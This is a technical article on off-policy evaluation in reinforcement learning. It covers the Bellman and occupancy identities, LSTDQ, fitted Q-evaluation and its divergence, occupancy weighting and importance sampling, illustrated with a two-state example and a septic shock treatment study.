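# Offline policy evaluation in infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes

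## What is estimated, and from what data

Offline policy evaluation, or off-policy evaluation (OPE), estimates how much long-run reward a decision policy would earn, using only records of decisions made under other policies. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions whose effects carry over from one step to the next. It overlaps with the statistical study of dynamic treatment regimes, which are rules for adjusting a patient's treatment as the illness develops. The policy being evaluated is the *target policy*, sometimes called the "evaluation policy". The policy that produced the records is the *behaviour policy*, sometimes called the "logging policy", and it may be a mixture, such as the habits of several hundred physicians.

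People usually want to know a policy's value in advance because trying it out costs money or puts people at risk. Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022), in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, list healthcare, education, robotics, dialogue systems and recommendation systems among the fields where this applies. A firm that recommends films or products can test a new policy on live users, but it first screens the candidates on old data, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes. Simulation is often impractical because patients, students and customers are part of the environment, and accurate simulators of human biology and psychology are hard to build (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*).

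### A treatment rule for septic shock

Septic shock is a life-threatening complication of infection in which blood pressure falls and organs begin to fail. Physicians first give norepinephrine to raise the pressure, but they have not settled when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for this decision from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They then evaluated the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

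Each hospital stay is a sequence of up to 120 one-hour steps. Fourteen measurements that change over time, such as vital signs and laboratory results, describe the patient at each step, along with fixed characteristics such as age. The action is whether to start vasopressin. The reward is a weighted score of death in hospital, blood pressure, serum lactate, a measure of organ failure and the norepinephrine dose.

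Clinicians gave vasopressin to 31% of patients in the external data, whereas 87% would have received it under the rule. The estimated reward was 31 points higher under the rule than under the clinicians' decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. For the 628 California patients alone, the estimated difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, so it is unclear from those data whether the rule is better or worse. In a separate regression, patients whose hourly treatment agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying (odds ratio 0.81), but this is an association among treated patients, not an estimate of the rule's value.

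No physician in the study was following the rule, so the estimate has to be inferred from treatments chosen for other reasons. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. In *ABC'S of AI*, an appraisal of the study for clinicians, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) agree that off-policy evaluation is suitable for generating hypotheses but cannot replace a prospective test.

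### The decision process and the value of a policy

The standard setting is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward law with mean r(s, a), a distribution d_0 over starting states, and a discount factor γ. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. Running a policy produces a *trajectory* consisting of a starting state s_0, an action a_0, a reward r_0, a next state s_1, and so on forever. A process that ends, such as a hospital stay, fits the same description if one adds a final state that repeats forever and gives zero reward.

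The quantity to estimate is the expected discounted sum of rewards under the target policy:

J(π) = E_π[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as one now. If no reward exceeds R_max, the discounted sum cannot exceed R_max/(1−γ), so an infinite sequence of rewards still has a finite value. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is the number of steps over which rewards carry most of the weight. The septic shock study used γ = 0.99, so its effective horizon is 100 hours, and a reward a day ahead counts about 79% as much as an immediate one. The choice of γ also affects how large the estimation error can be.

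Multiplying J(π) by 1−γ gives the *normalised value*, which is on the same scale as a single reward. At γ = 0.99, J(π) is 100 times the normalised value. Papers differ in which of the two they report. Jiang and Xie use J(π), while *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Uehara, Huang and Jiang, 2020) uses the normalised value.

### The logged data

A log is a collection of trajectories in which the behaviour policy chose the actions. Many estimators need only individual transitions (s, a, r, s′), which consist of a state, the action taken there, the reward, and the next state. For these estimators, the analyst splits each trajectory into transitions. The *offline data distribution* ν(s, a) is the frequency of each state-action pair among these transitions.

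Theorists usually treat the transitions as independent draws, although neighbouring transitions from one patient are not independent. Uehara, Huang and Jiang note that their method works without independence as long as averages over the data are close to the corresponding expectations. A single long trajectory meets this condition if the process keeps returning to all its states and the influence of its starting state fades over time.

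The analyst knows the target policy but not the transition and reward laws. Papers differ on whether the behaviour policy is known. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) assumes it is, which is reasonable when a computer made the logged choices and stored their probabilities. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) treats it as unknown, which is realistic for hospital records. Many papers assume that the starting distribution d_0 is known; otherwise, one can average over the first states in the log.

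### The value as an average at the start

The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s and following the target policy from then on. Its average over the actions that the target policy would choose in s, written Q(s, π), is the state value V(s).

Every trajectory begins with some pair (s_0, a_0), and given that pair the expected discounted reward is Q(s_0, a_0) by definition. Averaging over the starting state and the target policy's first action gives the *start-value identity*:

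J(π) = E[ Q(s_0, π) ], with s_0 drawn from d_0

An estimate of the Q-function is therefore enough to estimate J(π), and it has to be accurate only on average over the starting states. The difficulty is that the log contains no trajectories in which the target policy kept control after the first action. The *Bellman equation* gets around this. Split the discounted sum that defines Q(s, a) into the immediate reward and everything after it. The later part is γ times a discounted sum that starts afresh from s′, and its expected value is Q(s′, π). Hence

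Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, π) | s, a ]

The behaviour policy does not appear in this equation. A logged transition provides the reward and next state that followed (s, a), and their distribution given (s, a) is the same whichever policy chose a. The action at s′ comes from the target policy, whose action probabilities the analyst can compute without more data. So a transition recorded under one policy carries information about the Q-function of another.

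A *Bellman update* replaces a function with the right-hand side of the equation, computed from that function. As Jiang and Xie recall, updating two functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ, so Q is the only function that the update leaves unchanged. For a single transition, the *temporal-difference error* is r + γQ(s′, π) − Q(s, a). It is usually not zero, because rewards and next states are random, but for the true Q-function it averages to zero at every state-action pair.

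### The value as an average over time

The other route to J(π) counts where the target policy spends its time. The *discounted occupancy* of a state-action pair is

d_π(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr_π(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The weights (1−γ)γ^t sum to 1 over all t, so the occupancies of all state-action pairs also sum to 1. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) explains occupancy as a discounted frequency of visits. Equivalently, if we run the target policy and stop after each step with probability 1−γ, d_π(s, a) is the probability that the last pair visited is (s, a).

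Now take the definition of J(π) and write the expected reward at step t as a sum over pairs, Σ Pr_π(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s, a). Multiplying by (1−γ)γ^t, adding over t and exchanging the order of the sums collects the probabilities of each pair into its occupancy:

(1−γ) J(π) = Σ d_π(s, a) r(s, a)

The normalised value is thus the average reward under the discounted occupancy. The log has frequencies ν instead of d_π, but one can correct for the difference. Define the *occupancy ratio* w(s, a) = d_π(s, a)/ν(s, a), and multiply and divide each term by ν(s, a). The result is the *occupancy identity*:

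(1−γ) J(π) = Σ ν(s, a) w(s, a) r(s, a) = E_ν[ w(s, a) r ]

The right-hand side is an average over the logged data, with each reward multiplied by w. Pairs get more weight if the target policy would visit them more often than they appear in the log, and less weight if it would visit them less often. The average of w over the data is 1, which gives a simple check on any estimate of w. Dividing by ν is valid only if the log contains every pair that the target policy would visit.

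Estimators that plug an estimated Q-function or occupancy ratio into these identities are *model-free*, because they do not estimate the transition law. A *model-based* estimator first fits the transition and reward laws to the data, then computes the target policy's value in the fitted process.

### A two-state example

The later sections apply each estimator to a two-state process small enough to solve by hand. The states are L (low) and H (high). Action 1 leads to H and action 0 leads to L, from either state. The reward is 1 for each step in H and 0 for each step in L, whatever the action. The process starts in L, and γ = 0.9, so the effective horizon is 10 steps. The behaviour policy picks action 1 half the time, and the target policy picks it 90% of the time. The log consists of long trajectories in which the four state-action pairs are equally common, so ν = 0.25 for each.

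Consider a policy that picks action 1 with probability p in both states. The two states offer the same prospects for the next step and differ only in the current reward, so V(H) = V(L) + 1. The Bellman equation for L is then

V(L) = 0 + 0.9 [ p V(H) + (1−p) V(L) ] = 0.9 [ V(L) + p ]

and its solution is V(L) = 9p. For the target policy p = 0.9, so J(π) = V(L) = 8.1 and V(H) = 9.1. For the behaviour policy p = 0.5 and the value is 4.5.

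The process is in L at step 0 and, under the target policy, in H with probability 0.9 at every later step. The steps after step 0 have a total discounted weight of γ = 0.9, so the occupancy of H is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and that of L is 0.19. The target policy takes action 1 with probability 0.9 in each state, which splits 0.81 into 0.729 and 0.081, and 0.19 into 0.171 and 0.019. Dividing each of these four values by 0.25 gives the ratios.

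| State, action | Reward | Next state | Q under target policy | Occupancy d_π | Share of data ν | Ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, 1 | 1 | H | 9.19 | 0.729 | 0.25 | 2.916 |
| H, 0 | 1 | L | 8.29 | 0.081 | 0.25 | 0.324 |
| L, 1 | 0 | H | 8.19 | 0.171 | 0.25 | 0.684 |
| L, 0 | 0 | L | 7.29 | 0.019 | 0.25 | 0.076 |

Both identities give a value of 8.1. At the start, 0.9 × 8.19 + 0.1 × 7.29 = 8.1. Over the data, only the two pairs in H earn a reward, so the sum is 0.25 × (2.916 + 0.324) = 0.81, and dividing by 1−γ gives 8.1.

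The unweighted average reward in the log is 0.5, which corresponds to a value of 5. This is far from the target policy's value of 8.1. It also differs from the behaviour policy's value of 4.5, because a long log gives the starting state no special weight, whereas J(π) always counts a first step in L at full weight.

### Conditions on the data

The identities are algebra. Reading them as statements about what would happen if someone ran the target policy takes four conditions.

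**Markov states.** Given the current state and action, the earlier history must not help to predict the reward or the next state. Otherwise the continuation after s′ depends on more than s′, and the Bellman equation in s and a fails. Murray and colleagues doubt that 14 current measurements are enough in septic shock, since two patients with the same readings may differ in whether they are improving and in the treatment they have already had. Uehara and colleagues' review shows that the smallest achievable error can grow exponentially with the number of steps when the process depends on its whole history, but only polynomially when it is Markov and the two policies overlap well. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) constructs processes with H stages in which the behaviour policy visits every hidden state often, yet the number of episodes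 needed for a fairly coarse estimate grows as (3/2)^H because that policy reacts to the history.

**Time-homogeneity** requires the transition and reward laws to stay the same over time. All transitions then provide information about the same Q-function, whenever they occur, so the error can fall as the total number of transitions grows, and even one long trajectory can be enough. If the laws drift, pooling the transitions mixes different processes. A later section covers what can be done in that case.

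**Overlap** requires every state-action pair that the target policy would visit to have a positive frequency in the data. If the behaviour policy in the two-state example always chose action 0, the log would contain only the pair (L, 0) with reward 0, and it would be the same whether the reward in H was 1 or 1,000. Positive frequency is a minimum, and the degree of coverage governs how precise an estimate can be. In the septic shock data, the rule called for vasopressin in 2,362 patients who were given it at some point, but only 338 of them (14%) received it in the hour that the rule indicated.

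Offline evaluation requires that nothing outside the recorded state influence both the behaviour policy's choice of action and what happens next. If physicians give vasopressin to patients who look worse in ways that the record does not capture, the drug will appear more harmful than it is. Randomising the logged actions given the recorded state prevents this problem, but observational records can't rule it out. The septic shock data, for example, lacked the source of infection and the time at which physicians brought it under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor associated with both adherence to the rule and mortality by a ratio of about 1.46 could explain the whole association between adherence and survival. Murray and colleagues regard that as only moderate protection against hidden factors. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*,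 adds *consistency*, which requires the recorded outcome to be the one that belongs to the action actually taken. For the septic shock rule, this means that starting vasopressin on the rule's advice must have the same effect as starting it on a physician's own judgement.

### How to measure the error of an estimate

An estimate computed from a random log is random. Its *bias* is the difference between its average over many hypothetical logs and the true value. Its *variance* is its average squared distance from that average. Its *mean squared error* is its average squared distance from the true value, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. Thomas and Brunskill take a low mean squared error as the goal of off-policy evaluation, so a small bias can be worth accepting if it greatly reduces the variance.

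In the two-state example, weighting the rewards removes bias but increases variance. Suppose n transitions are drawn independently, with the four pairs equally likely. Estimating J(π) as 10 times the plain average reward gives a bias of 5 − 8.1 = −3.1 and a variance of 25/n. Estimating it as 10 times the average of w times the reward, using the exact ratios in the table, gives no bias, but the variance is about 150/n because a quarter of the transitions have a weight of almost 3. With 10 transitions, the plain average has the lower mean squared error, 12.1 against 15.0. The weighted average is better from 13 transitions on, and with 1,000 its error is 0.15, compared with 9.6 for the plain average.

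## Fitting a value function to logged transitions, from 1996

An estimate of the Q-function is enough to estimate J(π). In most logs, however, a given state-action pair occurs at most once, so the analyst cannot estimate Q separately for each pair. The estimators below restrict Q to a class of functions, such as weighted sums of chosen features or the functions a neural network can represent, and search that class for a function that satisfies the Bellman equation as well as the data allow.

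### Least-squares temporal-difference learning

Suppose the class consists of the functions Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ, where φ(s, a) is a list of d numerical *features* of the state-action pair and θ is a list of d coefficients. Suppose also that the true Q-function is in the class, which is the *realizability* condition. Its temporal-difference error then averages to zero at every pair, and the average stays at zero if we multiply the error by any function of s and a. Multiplying by each feature in turn gives d linear equations for the d coefficients:

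A θ = b, where A = E_ν[ φ(s, a) (φ(s, a) − γ φ(s′, π))ᵀ ] and b = E_ν[ φ(s, a) r ]

Here φ(s′, π) is the average of the next state's features over the target policy's actions. If A is invertible, θ = A⁻¹b. In practice, one replaces the two expectations with averages over the log, solves the system once, and averages the resulting Q over the starting states.

In *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning*, Bradtke and Barto (1996) derived the least-squares method for estimating the state values of the policy that generated the data. The method has no step size, whereas earlier, incremental temporal-difference methods adjusted the coefficients after each transition using a step size that the user had to tune. In Bradtke and Barto's simulation of a 50-state process, the recursive version of their method converged quickly, but the incremental method did not reach the required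 accuracy at any setting they tried.

Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), in *Least-Squares Policy Iteration*, extended the method to Q-functions under the name LSTDQ, which made it usable off-policy. The target policy enters only through φ(s′, π), so the logged actions can come from any source, and the same log can be used to evaluate any number of policies. Lagoudakis and Parr wanted to improve policies rather than evaluate them. On a chain of four states, their method found the best policy from 50 transitions with random actions, although the estimated Q-values still had fairly large errors. Such errors matter little for ranking actions, but in policy evaluation they directly affect the value estimate.

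The two-state example can use four features, each equal to 1 for one state-action pair and 0 for the others. The equations Aθ = b are then the Bellman equations of the four pairs. Because the example's rewards and next states are deterministic, a log with one transition from each pair gives exactly 8.1, without the variance caused by weighting the rewards.

Three features are also enough, because the true Q-function equals 7.29, plus 1 in state H, plus 0.9 for action 1. With these three, LSTDQ gives 8.1 even if the log lacks the pair (H, 1), where the target policy spends 73% of its discounted time. The estimate for that pair then relies on the assumption that the effects of state and action add up, which cannot be tested with such a log.

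### The current features as an instrument

The choice of φ(s, a) as the multiplier matters because the next state is random. The Bellman equation looks like a regression of the reward on X = φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, π), and ordinary least squares would use X itself as the multiplier. But the logged X is a noisy version of its average given s and a, and multiplying X by itself squares the noise, which then does not average out. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem. A standard remedy is an *instrumental variable*, a quantity that is correlated with the true regressor but not with the noise. Bradtke and Barto proved that φ(s, a) qualifies, because it is fixed given s and a, while the noise in X averages to zero given s and a.

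Ignoring this can cause considerable bias. Suppose the target policy had produced the log in the two-state example, and the analyst fits one value per state. With unlimited data, least squares on X gives V(L) = 8.50 and V(H) = 9.06, but the true values are 8.1 and 9.1. The average squared temporal-difference error includes the variance of the next state's value, and least squares lowers that variance by moving the two values closer together. Using the current features as the instrument gives the true values. Drawing two independent next states from the same pair would also remove the bias from least squares on X, but Lagoudakis and Parr point out that this is virtually impossible without a simulator.

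LSTDQ can still fail when A is singular or nearly singular. For given features and data, A is singular at only finitely many values of γ, but near those values a small sampling error in b becomes a large error in θ. Lagoudakis and Parr suggest adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to A. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes LSTDQ as one of the few methods with guarantees when realizability is the only assumption about the function class. The guarantees also require a suitable measure of coverage, which a later section defines.

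When there are more features than transitions, the estimated A never has an inverse. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by modelling Q as a sum of smooth curves, one for each state variable and action. The method assumes that only a few variables matter and penalises the coefficients of each curve as a group. Its error bound grows only with the logarithm of the total number of state variables. The bound shrinks with more trajectories or more time steps, so a few long trajectories can suffice.

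### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) replaces the linear system by a series of ordinary regressions, and so works with function classes for which no closed-form solution exists. It starts from a function Q_0, usually zero. At each iteration one computes a target for every transition from the current function, then fits the next function to those targets:

Q_{k+1} = the f in the class that minimises Σ_i [ r_i + γ Q_k(s_i′, π) − f(s_i, a_i) ]²

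The random next state now appears only in the target. Regression averages out noise in the target, so no instrumental variable is needed. Any regression method can be used, including decision trees and neural networks.

The procedure descends from fitted Q iteration, which Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel first described in 2003. Their *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (2005) named the algorithm and studied it with several kinds of regression tree. Fitted Q iteration is meant to find the best policy, so its target uses the highest Q-value among the actions at s′. Replacing that maximum with the average Q-value under the target policy gives an evaluation method. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) proposed this method under the name FQE, as part of a method for learning policies that must satisfy constraints. The paper reported strong results in a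 task with a long horizon, but left it to later work to compare FQE's bias and variance with those of other estimators. A later section reports benchmarks that have since made that comparison.

If each regression is exact and Q_0 is zero, Q_k is the expected discounted reward over the first k steps. In the two-state example the estimate of J(π) after k updates is

8.1 (1 − 0.9^(k−1))

The estimate is 0 after one update, because the process starts in L and earns nothing there. It is 4.96 after 10 updates and about 8.05 after 50. At γ = 0.99, the rewards left out fall below 1% of the largest possible value after about 460 updates. Ernst and colleagues recommend fixing the number of iterations in advance from a bound of this kind. Another option is to stop when successive functions hardly differ, but with some regression methods the functions never converge.

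### Divergence although the true function is in the class

With linear features, any coefficients at which FQE settles satisfy Aθ = b, the equation that LSTDQ solves. But FQE can move away from these coefficients, as in an example with two states, x and y, and one action. Every step leads to y, all rewards are zero, and half of the logged transitions start in each state. The single feature is 1 in x and 2 in y, so the class contains the functions with value θ in x and 2θ in y. The true Q-function is zero everywhere, so it is in the class, with θ = 0.

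Suppose the current coefficient is θ. Every transition leads to y, so every target equals 2γθ. The least-squares coefficient is the sum of feature times target divided by the sum of squared features:

new θ = (1 × 2γθ + 2 × 2γθ) / (1² + 2²) = (6γ/5) θ

If γ exceeds 5/6, the coefficient grows at each update. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 1.08, so a coefficient of 1 becomes about 47 after 50 updates. Starting from exactly zero avoids the problem only because this example has no noise. If the rewards fluctuated around zero, the first regression would produce a small nonzero coefficient, which would then grow. More data would reduce that first error but leave the multiplier at 1.08.

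LSTDQ solves the same problem without iterating. Here b = 0 and

A = ½ [ 1 × (1 − 2γ) + 2 × (2 − 2γ) ] = (5 − 6γ)/2

so the answer is θ = 0 unless γ = 5/6, where A vanishes. With noisy rewards, the error in θ is the error in b divided by A. At γ = 0.9 that multiplies the noise by 5 in absolute value, and at γ = 0.83 by 100.

Van der Laan and Kallus (2025) explain in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* that the divergence comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring the size of a function. A Bellman update shrinks the largest difference between two functions. A least-squares fit to a linear class cannot increase their average squared difference over the data. Each operation may increase differences under the other's measure, so alternating between them can make differences grow under both. The table follows one FQE iteration in the example at γ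 = 0.9, starting from θ = 1. Since the true function is zero, each number is also the size of the error.

| Measure of size | Start | After the Bellman update | After the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Root mean square over the data | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.71 |

All the targets are 1.80, yet the fitted function reaches 2.16 in y because the line has to pass through zero, and a slope that fits x overshoots in y. Regression methods that predict a weighted average of the targets, such as nearest neighbours, cannot overshoot this way. Ernst and colleagues proved that fitted Q iteration converges with such methods if the averaging weights stay the same from one iteration to the next. In their experiments, however, a type of tree without this guarantee consistently outperformed a type with it.

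Two-step updates also weaken the growth. A Bellman update over two steps shrinks the largest difference by a factor of γ² instead of γ, so the multiplier in the example would be 6γ²/5, or 0.972 at γ = 0.9. Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, combine the one-step and two-step equations with weights 1−α and α, which gives a contraction factor of (1−α)γ + αγ². They look for a value function whose mixed errors average to zero against a set of test functions, instead of using FQE. A later section explains this approach. Because the behaviour policy chose the logged actions, the second step requires a correction by a product of two ratios of action probabilities, and such products increase the variance.

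### Bellman completeness

The classical condition that rules out this kind of divergence is *Bellman completeness*, which requires that applying one Bellman update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. With unlimited data, each regression then returns the Bellman update itself, and FQE converges as fast as the exact iteration. With finite data, if each regression comes within ε of the exact update at every state-action pair, the errors add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ).

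The class of all functions on a finite set of pairs is complete. The three-feature class in the two-state example is also complete, because updating a constant gives a constant plus the reward in H, and updating the feature for H adds a multiple of the feature for action 1. The one-feature class is not complete, because updating the function with values θ in x and 2θ in y gives 2γθ in both states, and no nonzero function in the class has equal values in both.

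Unlike the usual requirement that a class be rich enough, completeness can be lost as well as gained when the class is enlarged. A larger class can approximate any given function at least as well as a smaller one, but it must also represent the updates of more functions. In the example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, because the update of zero is zero when all rewards are zero. Enlarging it to all multiples of the feature destroys completeness, even though the class still contains the true function. Adding a constant feature restores completeness, since the two features together can represent any function on two states. An analyst who adds features or widens a neural network to improve the fit may therefore make FQE less stable.

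A weaker version of the completeness condition bounds the *inherent Bellman error*, the largest distance from the class to the Bellman update of any function in it. In the worst case, some assumption beyond realizability and ordinary coverage is necessary, as a later section explains, but it need not be completeness.

### Weighting the regression by occupancy

Van der Laan and Kallus leave the targets and the function class alone and change the weights in the regression. They posted their paper in December 2025 and have since revised it. Lagoudakis and Parr had already suggested in 2003 that one could estimate the distribution of the data and reweight the fit towards a preferred distribution, but they did not pursue the idea. The weighted version of FQE is

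Q_{k+1} = the f in the class that minimises Σ_i w_β(s_i, a_i) [ r_i + γ Q_k(s_i′, π) − f(s_i, a_i) ]²

The weight w_β is the occupancy ratio d_β(s, a)/ν(s, a). It differs from the ratio w of the previous section because the occupancy d_β uses a discount factor β that may differ from γ, and because it starts from the states in the log instead of from d_0.

These weights work because the regression and the Bellman update are then stable in the same measure, the average squared difference under d_β. Let h be the difference between two functions. Their Bellman updates differ by γ times the expected value of h at the next pair. The square of an expectation is at most the expectation of the square, so it is enough to bound the average of h² one step after a pair drawn from d_β. By its definition, d_β is a mixture: with probability 1−β a fresh start, and with probability β one step on from a pair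 drawn from d_β. The average of h² one step on is therefore at most 1/β times its average under d_β. Taking the square root, the Bellman update multiplies distances by at most

γ/√β

This is below 1 whenever β exceeds γ². If the class is convex, least squares with weights w_β cannot increase distances in this measure, so every iteration brings the function closer to a unique limit. If the class contains the true Q-function, that function is the limit, and completeness is not required. Ordinary neural networks do not form a convex class, so the theorem does not cover them.

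In the one-feature example, take γ = β = 0.9. Half of the logged states are x, and the process never returns there, so the occupancy of x is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and that of y is 0.95. The weights are 0.1 for x and 1.9 for y. The new multiplier is

0.9 × (0.05 × 1 × 2 + 0.95 × 2 × 2) / (0.05 × 1² + 0.95 × 2²) = 0.9 × 3.9/3.85 ≈ 0.912

compared with 1.08 before and with the guaranteed bound of √0.9 ≈ 0.949. After 50 updates a coefficient of 1 has shrunk to about 0.01.

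A larger β strengthens the contraction but tends to make the weights more variable, because d_β then depends more on the distant future. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest β = γ as a default, which gives a contraction factor of √γ. If the class does not contain the true Q-function, the limit can be further from it than the best function in the class is, but at most 1/(1−√γ) times as far. This bound is about 19 at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is loose at long horizons.

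The value estimate can be exact even when the fitted function is wrong. Suppose β = γ, the weights are exact, the occupancy starts from d_0, and the class lets one add a small constant to any function. The best constant makes the weighted temporal-difference errors average to zero, and that average is the error of the normalised value. In the two-state example, a class containing only constants models Q very poorly. With this class, ordinary FQE converges to 5, the same as the unweighted average reward, while weighted FQE converges to 8.1. If the occupancy started from the logged states, weighted FQE would give 8.6, the average value over those states rather than the value from L.

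### How much the weights help, and how accurate they must be

The experiments of van der Laan and Kallus are stronger evidence for the explanation of the divergence than for a practical gain. One uses a seven-state process that Leemon Baird designed in 1995 to make value estimates diverge. The target policy always moves to a central state, while the behaviour policy often moves to one of the other six. The other tests use randomly generated processes with 100 states and five features, and a function class that contains the true Q-function but is not complete. In both settings, unweighted FQE converged slowly or diverged as conditions became harder, while weighted FQE remained stable. The weights were the exact occupancy ratios, which an analyst would not know in practice.

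The test with estimated weights used a simulated cart that balances a pole, with 25,000 transitions per log and γ = β = 0.98. Over 50 logs, weighting reduced the mean absolute error of the value by 14%, from 6.00 to 5.15, and gave the smaller error in 44 logs. The mismatch was mild, because the target policy was a somewhat more random version of the behaviour policy and the weighted logs retained about 76% of their effective sample size. Van der Laan and Kallus solved directly for the limit of each method instead of iterating, so the comparison shows that the weighted limit was more accurate but does not test whether estimated weights prevent divergence.

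Weighted FQE needs the occupancy ratio, which in practice must be estimated from the same kind of log. Van der Laan and Kallus do so with a separate iterative fit that uses no rewards; a later section covers such methods. With the ratio, one could also skip the Q-function and average the weighted rewards, as in the occupancy identity, but the result depends less on the ratio when it is used in the regression. In their error bound, the error in the weights is multiplied by how far Bellman updates fall outside the function class. If the class is complete, errors in the weights do no lasting harm. If it merely contains the true Q-function, their effect shrinks faster than the errors do, under mild smoothness conditions.

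When β = γ, a sufficient condition for stability is that every weight is within a fraction (1−γ)/(1+γ) of its true value. This is about 5% at γ = 0.9 and 0.5% at γ = 0.99, which would be hard to achieve. The one-feature example tolerates much larger errors. At γ = 0.9, FQE converges there as long as x receives less than a third of the total weight, although its correct share is only 5%. But reweighting can't help if the log contains only transitions from x, because the multiplier is then 2γ whatever weight they receive.

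## Reweighting whole trajectories, from 2000

A fitted value function can be inaccurate if its function class is wrong. *Importance sampling* relies on the behaviour policy's action probabilities instead of a function class. It weights each logged trajectory by how much more or less likely it is under the target policy than under the behaviour policy. In *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) applied this classical statistical technique to off-policy evaluation and compared several forms of it.

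### The unknown transition probabilities cancel

Let b(a | s) be the probability that the behaviour policy chooses action a in state s. Under the target policy, the states and actions in the first T steps of a trajectory have probability

d_0(s_0) × π(a_0 | s_0) P(s_1 | s_0, a_0) × π(a_1 | s_1) P(s_2 | s_1, a_1) × …

Under the behaviour policy the expression is the same, except that b replaces π. Dividing the first by the second removes the starting distribution and every transition probability, and leaves a product of one-step ratios:

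ρ_{0:T−1} = [π(a_0 | s_0) / b(a_0 | s_0)] × … × [π(a_{T−1} | s_{T−1}) / b(a_{T−1} | s_{T−1})]

The reward probabilities cancel in the same way. An analyst who knows both policies can therefore compute the weight of a trajectory without knowing anything about the process.

Let G be the discounted sum of rewards over the T steps. Its expected value under the target policy is a sum over trajectories of probability times G. Multiplying and dividing each term by the trajectory's probability under the behaviour policy gives

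E_π[G] = E_b[ρ_{0:T−1} G]

The average of ρ_{0:T−1} G over the logged trajectories is thus an unbiased estimate of the target policy's value over T steps if b is positive wherever π is. In a process that never ends, one has to cut the trajectories at some T, which adds a bias that a later section covers.

### Per-decision and weighted forms

The trajectory estimator multiplies an early reward by the ratios of actions taken long afterwards, which cannot have affected it. The *per-decision* estimator of Precup and colleagues drops those ratios and averages

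Σ_t γ^t ρ_{0:t} r_t

This is also unbiased. Given the history up to any step, the next ratio has expected value Σ_a b(a | s) π(a | s)/b(a | s) = 1, so the later ratios average to 1 and only add noise.

*Weighted* importance sampling, also called self-normalised, divides the weighted sum of returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trajectories. The estimate therefore always lies between the smallest and largest return in the log, however large the weights are. It is biased, because with a single trajectory the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, whose average is the value of the behaviour policy, not of the policy being evaluated. The estimator is still *consistent*: it converges to the true value as the number of trajectories grows, because the average weight converges to 1.

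The 2000 paper combines the two ideas in a weighted per-decision formula, which divides by the total discounted weight over all steps. The formula converges to the value divided by the expected discounted length of a trajectory, although Precup and colleagues call it consistent. In a process that never ends, this limit is the normalised value. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) gives a version that normalises the weights separately at each step and converges to the value itself.

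Precup and colleagues tested the estimators on 100 randomly generated processes with 100 states and two actions. The target policy chose the first action 80% of the time, and the behaviour policy chose it either 50% or 20% of the time. Ordinary importance sampling learned slowly and had high variance, but the weighted form did much better. Per-decision weighting was fairly efficient with the 50% policy but slow with the 20% policy. Their weighted per-decision estimator did surprisingly poorly, possibly because of its normalisation. Except with small numbers of episodes, the most accurate method was *tree backup*, which uses no behaviour probabilities. At each step it combines the logged outcome of the action taken with current value estimates for the other actions, so it is closer to the temporal-difference methods of the previous section.

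### How the variance grows

The average of ρ² over the behaviour policy's actions in state s is

Σ_a π(a | s)² / b(a | s)

This equals 1 if the two policies agree in s and exceeds 1 otherwise. If it is at least 1 + c in every state, the second moment of a product of T ratios is at least (1 + c)^T. The mean of the product is always 1, so its variance is at least (1 + c)^T − 1, which grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory.

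In the two-state example, the one-step ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for action 1 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for action 0, each with probability one half. Its second moment is (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64. The second moment of the product is 1.64^10, or about 141, for 10 ratios and about 5.5 × 10^10 for 50.

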